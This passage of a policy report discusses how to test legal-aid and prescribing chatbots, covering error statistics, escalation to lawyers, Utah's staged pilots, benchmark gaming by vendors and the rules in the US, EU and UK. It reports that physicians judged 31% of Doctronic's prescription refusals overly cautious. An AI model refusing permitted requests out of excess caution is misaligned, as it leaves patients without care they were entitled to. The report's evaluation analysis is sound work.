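Related cases cause a different problem. Staff who are short of real messages might take 30 of them and have a model write ten versions of each. They would have 300 test items but only 30 legal situations. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a set is worth:

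effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a chatbot always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, ρ is 1 and the 300 items count as 30 independent cases. A test with no errors then supports an error rate below about 10%. If ρ is 0.5, the items count as about 55 cases and the limit is roughly 5%.

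Different kinds of evidence can also fail for the same reason, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering this. If the same lawyer wrote the chatbot's documents, the test questions and the answer key, a rule she misunderstands will be wrong in all three, and the chatbot will be marked correct for repeating her mistake.

### How bad the errors are

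Some chatbots make fewer errors than others but more serious ones. Suppose that in 10,000 replies to tenants, chatbot A makes 500 errors and chatbot B makes 100. B is more accurate, at 99% against 95%. But if one of A's errors and 20 of B's are serious enough to put a tenant's home at risk, tenants are safer with A.

Benchmarks rarely measure the size of errors. An exception is a study from June 2026 by Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, which repeated a 2016 statistics competition with a language model. Entrants had to write one script that would estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets without seeing the data. The organisers had generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the true effects. The main measure was the root mean squared error:

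RMSE = √((1/7,700) × Σ((estimated effect − true effect) / σ)²)

Errors are in units of σ, the standard deviation of the outcome in each dataset, so they are all on one scale. Statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

Perrett and colleagues gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the human entrants' instructions 20 times. Three of the resulting scripts would not run. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranked experts. Five failed catastrophically, with errors of 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations. The experts' scores were much more consistent, with a standard deviation of only 0.029.

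Scoring the model by how many scripts ran would have given it 85%. The average error of those scripts was about 19 billion standard deviations, but that is no better as a summary because none of them had an error close to it. A user needs to know that about a quarter of the attempts were disastrous and that two fifths were respectable.

The study covers one task and a model that is now old. The experts also had an advantage, because they could check their scripts before entering them and nobody checked the model's. The largest errors may not be the most dangerous. Anyone who saw a treatment effect of 100 billion standard deviations would know it was wrong, while an error of 3 standard deviations might get into a report. Likewise, a tenant would question a deadline of 3,000 days but might well believe "ten days" when the answer is seven. The office should therefore grade errors by the harm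 they could do and how likely the tenant is to notice them.

The eight respectable scripts used an existing software package for the difficult statistics. Most of the others failed because the model wrote the method from scratch and made mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the least certain data. The office could reduce the same kind of risk by having its lawyers write the paragraphs on deadlines and letting the model only choose among them.

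### Passing questions to a person

The office can lower the error rate by letting the chatbot answer fewer questions. In the invented figures below, the chatbot would make 200 serious errors if it answered all 20,000 questions, and a disproportionate share of those errors would be on the questions it is least sure about.

| Share passed to lawyers | Questions answered by the chatbot | Serious errors left | Error rate | Lawyers' time at 15 minutes each |
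|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 200 | 1.0% | None |
| 20% | 16,000 | 80 | 0.5% | 1,000 hours |
| 40% | 12,000 | 40 | 0.3% | 2,000 hours |

The first 1,000 hours remove 120 errors from the chatbot's replies, and the next 1,000 remove 40. These reductions depend on the chatbot passing on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. If it passed on 20% of questions at random, 160 errors would remain and the error rate would still be 1%. A chatbot that has learned an outdated notice period would not flag it as uncertain, so those errors would get through.

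Fixed rules can catch some cases that a measure of doubt misses. Legion, a company that uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, must hand a patient over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or whenever the patient asks. The office's list of triggers might include a hearing within three days, a lockout, any mention of violence, and a request for a human.

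Results from Doctronic, another company that renews prescriptions in Utah, show errors in both its approvals and its refusals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They considered 31% of its refusals overly cautious. Of every 1,000 requests, the system would approve about 65 that the first physician wanted to look into further, and needlessly hold up about 87. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more, which would reduce the needless delays but might also increase the number of approvals that physicians question.

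Doctronic also has a higher figure, the 97% of cases in which either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. But the second physician apparently saw only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

Instead of passing doubtful questions on, the office could have a lawyer read every reply before it goes out. At three minutes each, 20,000 replies would take 1,000 hours, the same time as answering a fifth of the questions from scratch. If she caught 80% of the 200 serious errors, 40 would remain, half as many as the 80 in the table. But the office would have to measure how many she catches, for example by slipping 20 replies with known errors into her queue. If she caught 16 of them, her true rate could plausibly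 be as low as 56%, which would leave 88 errors, slightly more than passing questions on would leave.

If she has time to open them, citations should help her, as they helped the law students in Los Angeles. She is likely to catch fewer errors after reading several hundred good replies in a row, so the office should repeat the check with known errors every few months.

### Releasing the system in stages

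Tests before launch can't cover everything users will do, so a careful organisation starts with few users and close supervision. Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, is an example. Adults with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system can prescribe a treatment without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

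For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. These two stages last at least twelve weeks in total. After that, physicians check only a sample of cases. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that they do this every week, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes a 10% sample each month, plus a review of every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

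To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement target is a reasonable filter for a small trial, because a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would match physicians in at least 95 of 100 cases only about 6% of the time. But Nolla says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch, so the system could meet the target without improving.

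The absence of serious adverse events is weaker evidence. Seeing none in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3%. Physicians in the first stage also stop any prescription they consider wrong, so a clean record shows that the system and the physicians are safe together. Only the second stage begins to provide evidence about the system working alone.

Legion's targets are stricter, at over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would have missed both, if the two companies measure agreement the same way. But doctors often disagree with one another, and if two doctors would make the same decision only 95% of the time, even an excellent system will struggle to reach 99% agreement with either. Disagreements also need sorting by risk, as well as counting. Doctronic does this, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's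 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and in the first three months it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

Nolla's permission also has limits that work like the lapse conditions in an assurance case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants it for 12 months and only for the services in the company's written proposal, and requires all parties to sign any change to that proposal.

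The legal-aid office could copy the stages, but it would have to change the timing of the reviews. A lawyer who reviews the previous week's replies every Monday may find a wrong answer about a three-day notice several days after the deadline. So the office should keep approving replies to urgent questions before they are sent, even after it stops doing so for questions such as what "notice to quit" means.

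Sampling is also slow to detect a change. At 20,000 questions a year, the office gets about 385 a week, and a 10% sample is about 38. If an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%, a week's sample has only a 32% chance of including one. Finding the first would take three weeks on average, and by then about a dozen tenants would have received a seriously wrong answer. Rerunning the fixed set of questions before each update is faster, as long as the set includes the kind of question that the model answers worse after the update.

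Acne patients can report a rash through the app, but a tenant who moves out because of bad advice may never learn that it was bad. A lack of complaints from tenants is therefore poor evidence that the advice is good. The office could phone a random sample of tenants a month later and ask what happened.

### Compared with the help tenants get now

These requirements for a chatbot are stricter than those most offices set for people. A new volunteer doesn't have to answer 300 test questions without a serious error, and the office may not know how often its own lawyers give wrong advice. In medicine, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts accept AI prescribing in principle but think it should meet requirements comparable to those for physicians, who train for years before they get a licence (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a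 doctor*).

Holding people and models to the same standard requires different tests, because the same result can mean different things for each. A law graduate who knows the rule on deadlines will usually think to ask when the notice arrived, while models that get the rule right often answer without that date. A chatbot can also give the same wrong notice period to everyone who uses it, whereas a volunteer who misremembers it misleads only the people she speaks to. These are good reasons to test a chatbot more than a volunteer, but not to demand perfection.

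The other part of the objection is that many people who would use the system now get no help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and gives this as a reason for the Legion pilot. Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that such shortages entitle the Doctronic pilot to thoughtful analysis. But in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

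An invented example shows when the objection holds for tenants. Each year 20,000 tenants write in, and lawyers can speak to 5,000 of them. Among those 5,000, 1% miss a deadline they could have met. Among the 15,000 who get no help, 10% miss such a deadline. If those 15,000 used the chatbot, 6% would miss one, including 1% whom the chatbot misled.

| Arrangement | Missed deadlines a year |
|---|---|
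| Lawyers for 5,000, nothing for the rest | 1,550 |
| Chatbot for everyone | 1,200 |
| Lawyers for 5,000, chatbot for the rest | 950 |

The office would be wrong to withhold the chatbot in the last arrangement, even though its errors cause 150 missed deadlines. But if the chatbot replaced the lawyers, 250 tenants would miss a deadline they would otherwise have met. The office should therefore check whether people who could have reached a lawyer use the chatbot instead.

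The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing fails if the chatbot doesn't help. In the spring of 2026, three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot did no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

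The office can start by testing its volunteers as well as the chatbot. If the lawyers grade both sets of replies without knowing who wrote each one, the office will learn whether its present service meets the limit of 1 serious error in 100 questions. If volunteers make a serious error on 3 in 100, the board may want to reconsider both the limit and the volunteers' training.

It can then compare results for tenants. When more people write than the lawyers can call back, a computer could randomly offer half of them the chatbot in addition to the usual leaflet and telephone queue. Nobody would lose any help they get now. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in missed deadlines from 10% to 6%, each group needs about:

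n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 720 tenants

The office gets about 385 messages a week, so it could include 1,440 tenants in four or five weeks if most of those who write could take part. That sample would be far too small to measure an error that affects one tenant in 1,000, so the lawyers would still have to grade replies. Court records would show who missed a hearing or a filing date, but not who moved out before the landlord went to court, so staff would have to phone tenants in both groups to find out who was still living in their homes.

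## Who can produce that evidence, and what do the rules require?

Testing a chatbot on 300 cases takes the legal-aid office's lawyers 100 hours, and the result applies to one product in one state, only until the law or the model changes. Every other office in the state could use the same result, but few organisations publish tests of this kind. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why in *There is no free benchmark*. They call a field legible when the public can find benchmark results for the systems people commonly use in it, and they conclude that legal AI is not legible.

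Part of their case is out of date. In 2025, they knew of no public benchmark for drafting briefs or answering legal research questions, but Vals AI and Harvey have since published tests of drafting and research. Those tests mostly rank general models, while law firms often buy finished products, and Harvey itself sells one.

### What each group lacks

Vendors have the money and technical skill to test their products, but they also choose the questions. After the Stanford-led team found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of the team's queries, the company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Both figures could be right, since the rate depends on what the tester asks, but outsiders can't check without knowing how the company built its test. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Every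 question in the test set was whether one case explicitly overruled another, and a program that only counts words gets nearly all of them right.

A vendor can also choose to publish only an average. Guha and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 overall but 0.77 on patients without a chest drain, whose condition was still untreated and could kill them.

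Law firms know what lawyers need from these tools because they hold the real documents and questions. But a firm that finds a better tool has an advantage over its rivals, which it would lose by publishing the results. Firms could share the cost of testing, but the largest would probably pay most and choose the tasks. The group might then test the tools thoroughly on contracts for company takeovers but never on eviction notices.

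Academics have less reason to favour a product, but many legal tools are sold only to institutions, and confidentiality prevents researchers from seeing most client files. Journals usually expect academics to publish their test data, which developers can then train on. Repeating a test on next year's version of a tool seldom makes a good paper, even if the first test could. Academics can have commercial ties too. One of the paper's authors advises AI companies and is a partner in an investment firm, and another has consulted for Casetext.

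Public bodies have a duty to serve everyone and do not sell a product. But bar associations and state courts rarely employ people who can design a benchmark, and a federal agency may know little about state law.

Local law makes all of this more expensive. The right answer to a question about an eviction can differ between counties and change from one year to the next, whereas the right reading of an X-ray for pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives. Guha and colleagues suggest that a proper test might have to cover every county every year. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so at 100 hours per county the work would take roughly 170 full-time lawyers each year.

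A more modest plan looks affordable. Testing each of the 50 states once would take 5,000 hours, and adding ten questions on each county's local rules would take about 10,000 more, which eight or nine lawyers could do. Ten questions could show whether a chatbot knows a county's most important rules, though they can't establish an error rate for that county. The larger obstacle is that no single organisation has a reason to pay for the whole programme.

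### Testing on three budgets

Guha and colleagues recommend different institutions for different situations. If the budget is large, they would have an independent body, such as a foundation, choose the tasks, run the tests every year and publish the results.

An organiser with about a tenth of the money could coordinate a consortium. Public bodies would lead in choosing the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would provide money and lawyers, and vendors would give technical help. The consortium would follow the example of MLPerf, which university researchers and large companies started in 2018 to measure the speed of machine-learning hardware. A legal consortium would be harder to hold together, because firms would join only if the tests covered their own work, and they might insist on seeing the results before anyone else.

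With a tenth of that budget, the best option is a grant for one narrow test. Guha and colleagues would give priority to tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, because those people are the least able to judge a tool for themselves. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures' November 2026 test of legal referrals comes close to this. The same priority makes sense for larger budgets, since a big law firm can usually pay for its own tests.

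### The face recognition precedent

The large-budget example is NIST's testing of face recognition, which began in 1994 with prototypes and later extended to commercial products. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers don't have, which makes it hard to tune a product to the test. Buyers can compare products on the same data and see how accurate each one is for particular groups of people. According to Guha and colleagues, the results have shaped the market.

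Legal advice is harder to test this way. Two photographs either show the same person or don't, so once NIST has labelled them, a computer can grade millions of comparisons. The labels also stay correct, whereas lawyers have to write the answers to legal questions and keep them up to date.

NIST is now applying the same approach to other kinds of AI through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), and set out the plan in July (NIST, 2026). Organisations can submit a private dataset with a task, developers can submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with their margins of error. AITE started with three tests, on quantum devices, genomics and video, and results from a single model.

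A group of legal-aid offices could in principle submit tenants' questions to NIST and have leading models tested on them. The group might wait a long time, because NIST will accept very few datasets at first and will favour those that are easy to add and likely to matter. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns that results on its current tasks may not carry over to new data, and that a score is not an endorsement.

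Participation is voluntary, and NIST accepts systems only from their owners, so a vendor that expects a poor result can stay away. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as part of a wider policy of voluntary testing, which includes agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### Vendors that stayed away

Vals AI let vendors choose which of seven tasks to enter for its first report on legal products, in February 2025. Harvey entered six and Thomson Reuters four, so each company's average covers a different mix of work. LexisNexis joined the study but withdrew from everything except legal research, according to Law360, which LexisNexis owns. Vals AI kept legal research for a separate report, published in October 2025, which contained no results for LexisNexis.

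At least one large vendor took part in the October study and then chose not to have its results published, according to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*, which quotes an Artificial Lawyer article that doesn't name the company. The article mentions a common complaint that the scores were three months old by publication, though this was also true for the vendors that stayed in. It also suggests that a market leader has more to lose, since finishing even one point behind a little-known rival would be embarrassing.

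When companies can withdraw after seeing their results, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the market as a whole performs, though a missing score doesn't prove that a product is bad. An organiser could require vendors to agree to publication before the test starts, but fewer might then enter. Buyers have more influence than organisers. A large firm or a state court system could refuse to buy from vendors that won't take part, or insist on a contract that lets it test the product and publish the results.

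### Private questions and a public partner

Private questions limit contamination, but readers have to trust the organiser's procedure as well as its answer key. Guha and colleagues cite an analysis which found that Chatbot Arena's organisers had let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Keeping questions secret does not prevent this. An organiser can keep the questions private and still publish the rules, the number of versions each company tried and a sample of questions. It can also release old questions once it has replaced them, if it can afford to keep writing new ones.

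Singapore has tried to make up for a public body's lack of technical staff by working with a company. Sehwag, who writes for Scale AI, explains that Singapore's IMDA contributed its knowledge of local regulation to SG-LegalClarify, while Scale AI contributed its experience of building benchmarks. The partners announced their collaboration in July 2026 and the benchmark in November, much faster than a government could normally build a testing team. They plan to release part of the benchmark.

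Scale AI also does business with model developers, which is a weakness in the arrangement. An outside check on the questions and grades would make the results easier to trust. The American government has a similar partnership with Scale AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the partnership's first product is a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

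### What the rules require

No major rule for deployers treats a general benchmark score as sufficient.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 | Use of a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers, including courts and benefits agencies | Start on 2 December 2027 | Can support a provider's tests if it fits the purpose |
| OMB memorandum | US federal agencies | In force | Can supplement tests of the agency's own use |
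| NIST guidance | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Voluntary, partly in draft | One kind of evidence among several |
| UK assurance guidance | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Voluntary | One kind of evidence among several |
| Lawyers' professional duties | Lawyers | In force, with differences between states | Can help in choosing a tool |

American state laws on frontier developers concern severe risks, such as large-scale loss of life, and not fitness for legal or policy work.

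The list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act includes systems that help judges research the law and apply it to a case, and systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The provider must test such a system against measures chosen in advance to suit its purpose, and state its accuracy in the instructions. For a benefits system, a benchmark made of real benefit decisions could therefore be useful evidence, but an MMLU score would be almost irrelevant.

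The deployer has separate duties to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. A public body must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. If the legal-aid office were in Europe, its chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, because the office neither judges cases nor awards benefits.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Operators of systems launched before the duties take effect generally have to comply only if they change the design significantly, but those with systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that launches a system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore have until August 2030, while one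 that launches in January 2028 must comply from the first day.

**US federal agencies.** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets their rules for using AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes decisions about benefits and immigration. A tool that sorts comments on a proposed rule would probably not count as high-impact.

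Before launch, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use. If it has no access to the model, it can send questions to the service, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. Sending questions directly seems better, because a vendor that receives the whole test set could tune its product to the test.

The agency must also compare the system with its existing process, train the staff who use it and keep monitoring it. People affected by a decision must have access to human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Someone who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment, but that person can work for the same agency, so this check is weaker than an outside review.

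Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if, for example, it would seriously impede critical work, and exempts small, temporary pilots under certain conditions.

This memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The idea of minimum practices has therefore survived a change of government, but the practices don't bind states, cities or charities.

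**NIST and its partners.** NIST's draft on benchmark testing, written mainly for technical staff, including those who work for deployers, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. Organisations can follow it in full and still have no evidence about their own users. The NAAIMES guide also leaves out how to build a new evaluation and how to interpret the results, the two things the legal-aid office most needs to know. NIST's draft method for custom assessments comes closer to meeting that need. NIST accepted comments on it until October 2026.

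**United Kingdom.** The British government's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024) is also voluntary. It lists performance testing alongside risk assessments, impact assessments and audits for bias or legal compliance. A department could include a benchmark score in its file, but it would still have to explain why the score is relevant and what happens when the system fails.

**Lawyers.** The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing professional duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts may not have to read every one herself if she has first tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A vendor's score on somebody else's documents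 would be a much weaker reason for lighter checking.

The opinion is only advisory, and each state sets its own rules for lawyers. Courts have since added requirements. In 2025, California told its courts to either ban generative AI or adopt a policy that includes checking its output for accuracy. Some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI, which Guha and colleagues consider a crude rule because it treats every tool and task alike. They think courts might write better rules if they knew how particular tools perform. Without that information, lawyers also find it harder to meet their duty of competence, but they still have to look up a case before citing it. More than 1,700 legal cases had involved invented facts, cases or laws by July 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026).

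### Who should have to test?

The best argument for making developers responsible for testing is that one good test can serve all their customers. If 500 offices each spent 100 hours on the same basic questions, their lawyers would spend 50,000 hours learning much the same thing. Developers can also correct the faults they find. Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to publish their internal test results, which are likely to be accurate because the vendors need them to improve their products.

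However, requiring companies to test their products doesn't guarantee that they will do so honestly. Volkswagen had to meet emissions limits, and it cheated by fitting its cars with software that detected when they were being tested. A developer also can't know which documents an office will load into a chatbot or how quickly the office's lawyers will answer urgent messages.

The best argument for putting the duty on deployers is that they choose the users, the instructions and the safeguards, and can switch the system off. New York City, for example, could have tested its business chatbot on local rules, whatever the underlying model's developer had done. But a duty that a government department can manage might be too much for an office with a few housing lawyers, which might give up on a useful tool or sign a form without doing the work.

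Public bodies could produce the missing evidence. A test result is useful to everyone once somebody has paid for it, so each organisation has a reason to wait for another to pay. Tenants have the most to lose from bad advice and can't commission a study. But public bodies may be slow, and their budgets can disappear. Guha and colleagues thought that, before recent government cuts, NIST would have been a good candidate to test legal AI.

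These arguments support dividing the work according to who controls each part. The vendor would report changes to the model and any failures it knows about. A state bar or court system would keep a private set of questions on state law and publish how each product performs. The office would test the product on its own documents and check that hand-offs to lawyers work and that tenants understand the replies. If 20 offices in the state shared the 100 hours of grading for the common questions, each would spend five hours and have more time to check whether a tenant with an urgent message hears from a lawyer the same day.
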